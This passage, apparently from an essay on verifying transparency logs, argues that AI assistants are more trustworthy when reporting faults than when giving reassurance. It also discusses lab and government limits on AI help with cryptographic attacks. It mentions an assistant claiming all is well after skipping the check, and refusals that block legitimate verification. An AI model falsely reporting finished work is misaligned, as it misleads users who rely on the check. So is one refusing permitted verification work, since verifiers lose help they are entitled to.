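An AI assistant is more useful for finding faults in a log than for giving reassurance, because the reader doesn't need to trust it as much when it reports a fault. If it reports that the operator signed two different roots for the same log size, it can supply both, and any other program can confirm the contradiction in a fraction of a second. If it reports that everything is in order, it may have skipped the work, and the reader can only repeat the check with another tool.

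AI assistants may also be restricted from giving verifiers the help they need most. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards against their models helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. The NSA is considering rules that would make it harder for commercial AI users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Such limits may well protect the internet while it moves to newer methods. But an assistant that refuses to attack a proof system can't tell its user whether the operator has already found a way to cheat. A deliberation's verifiers would therefore need an exemption, and the public would need some say in who receives one.
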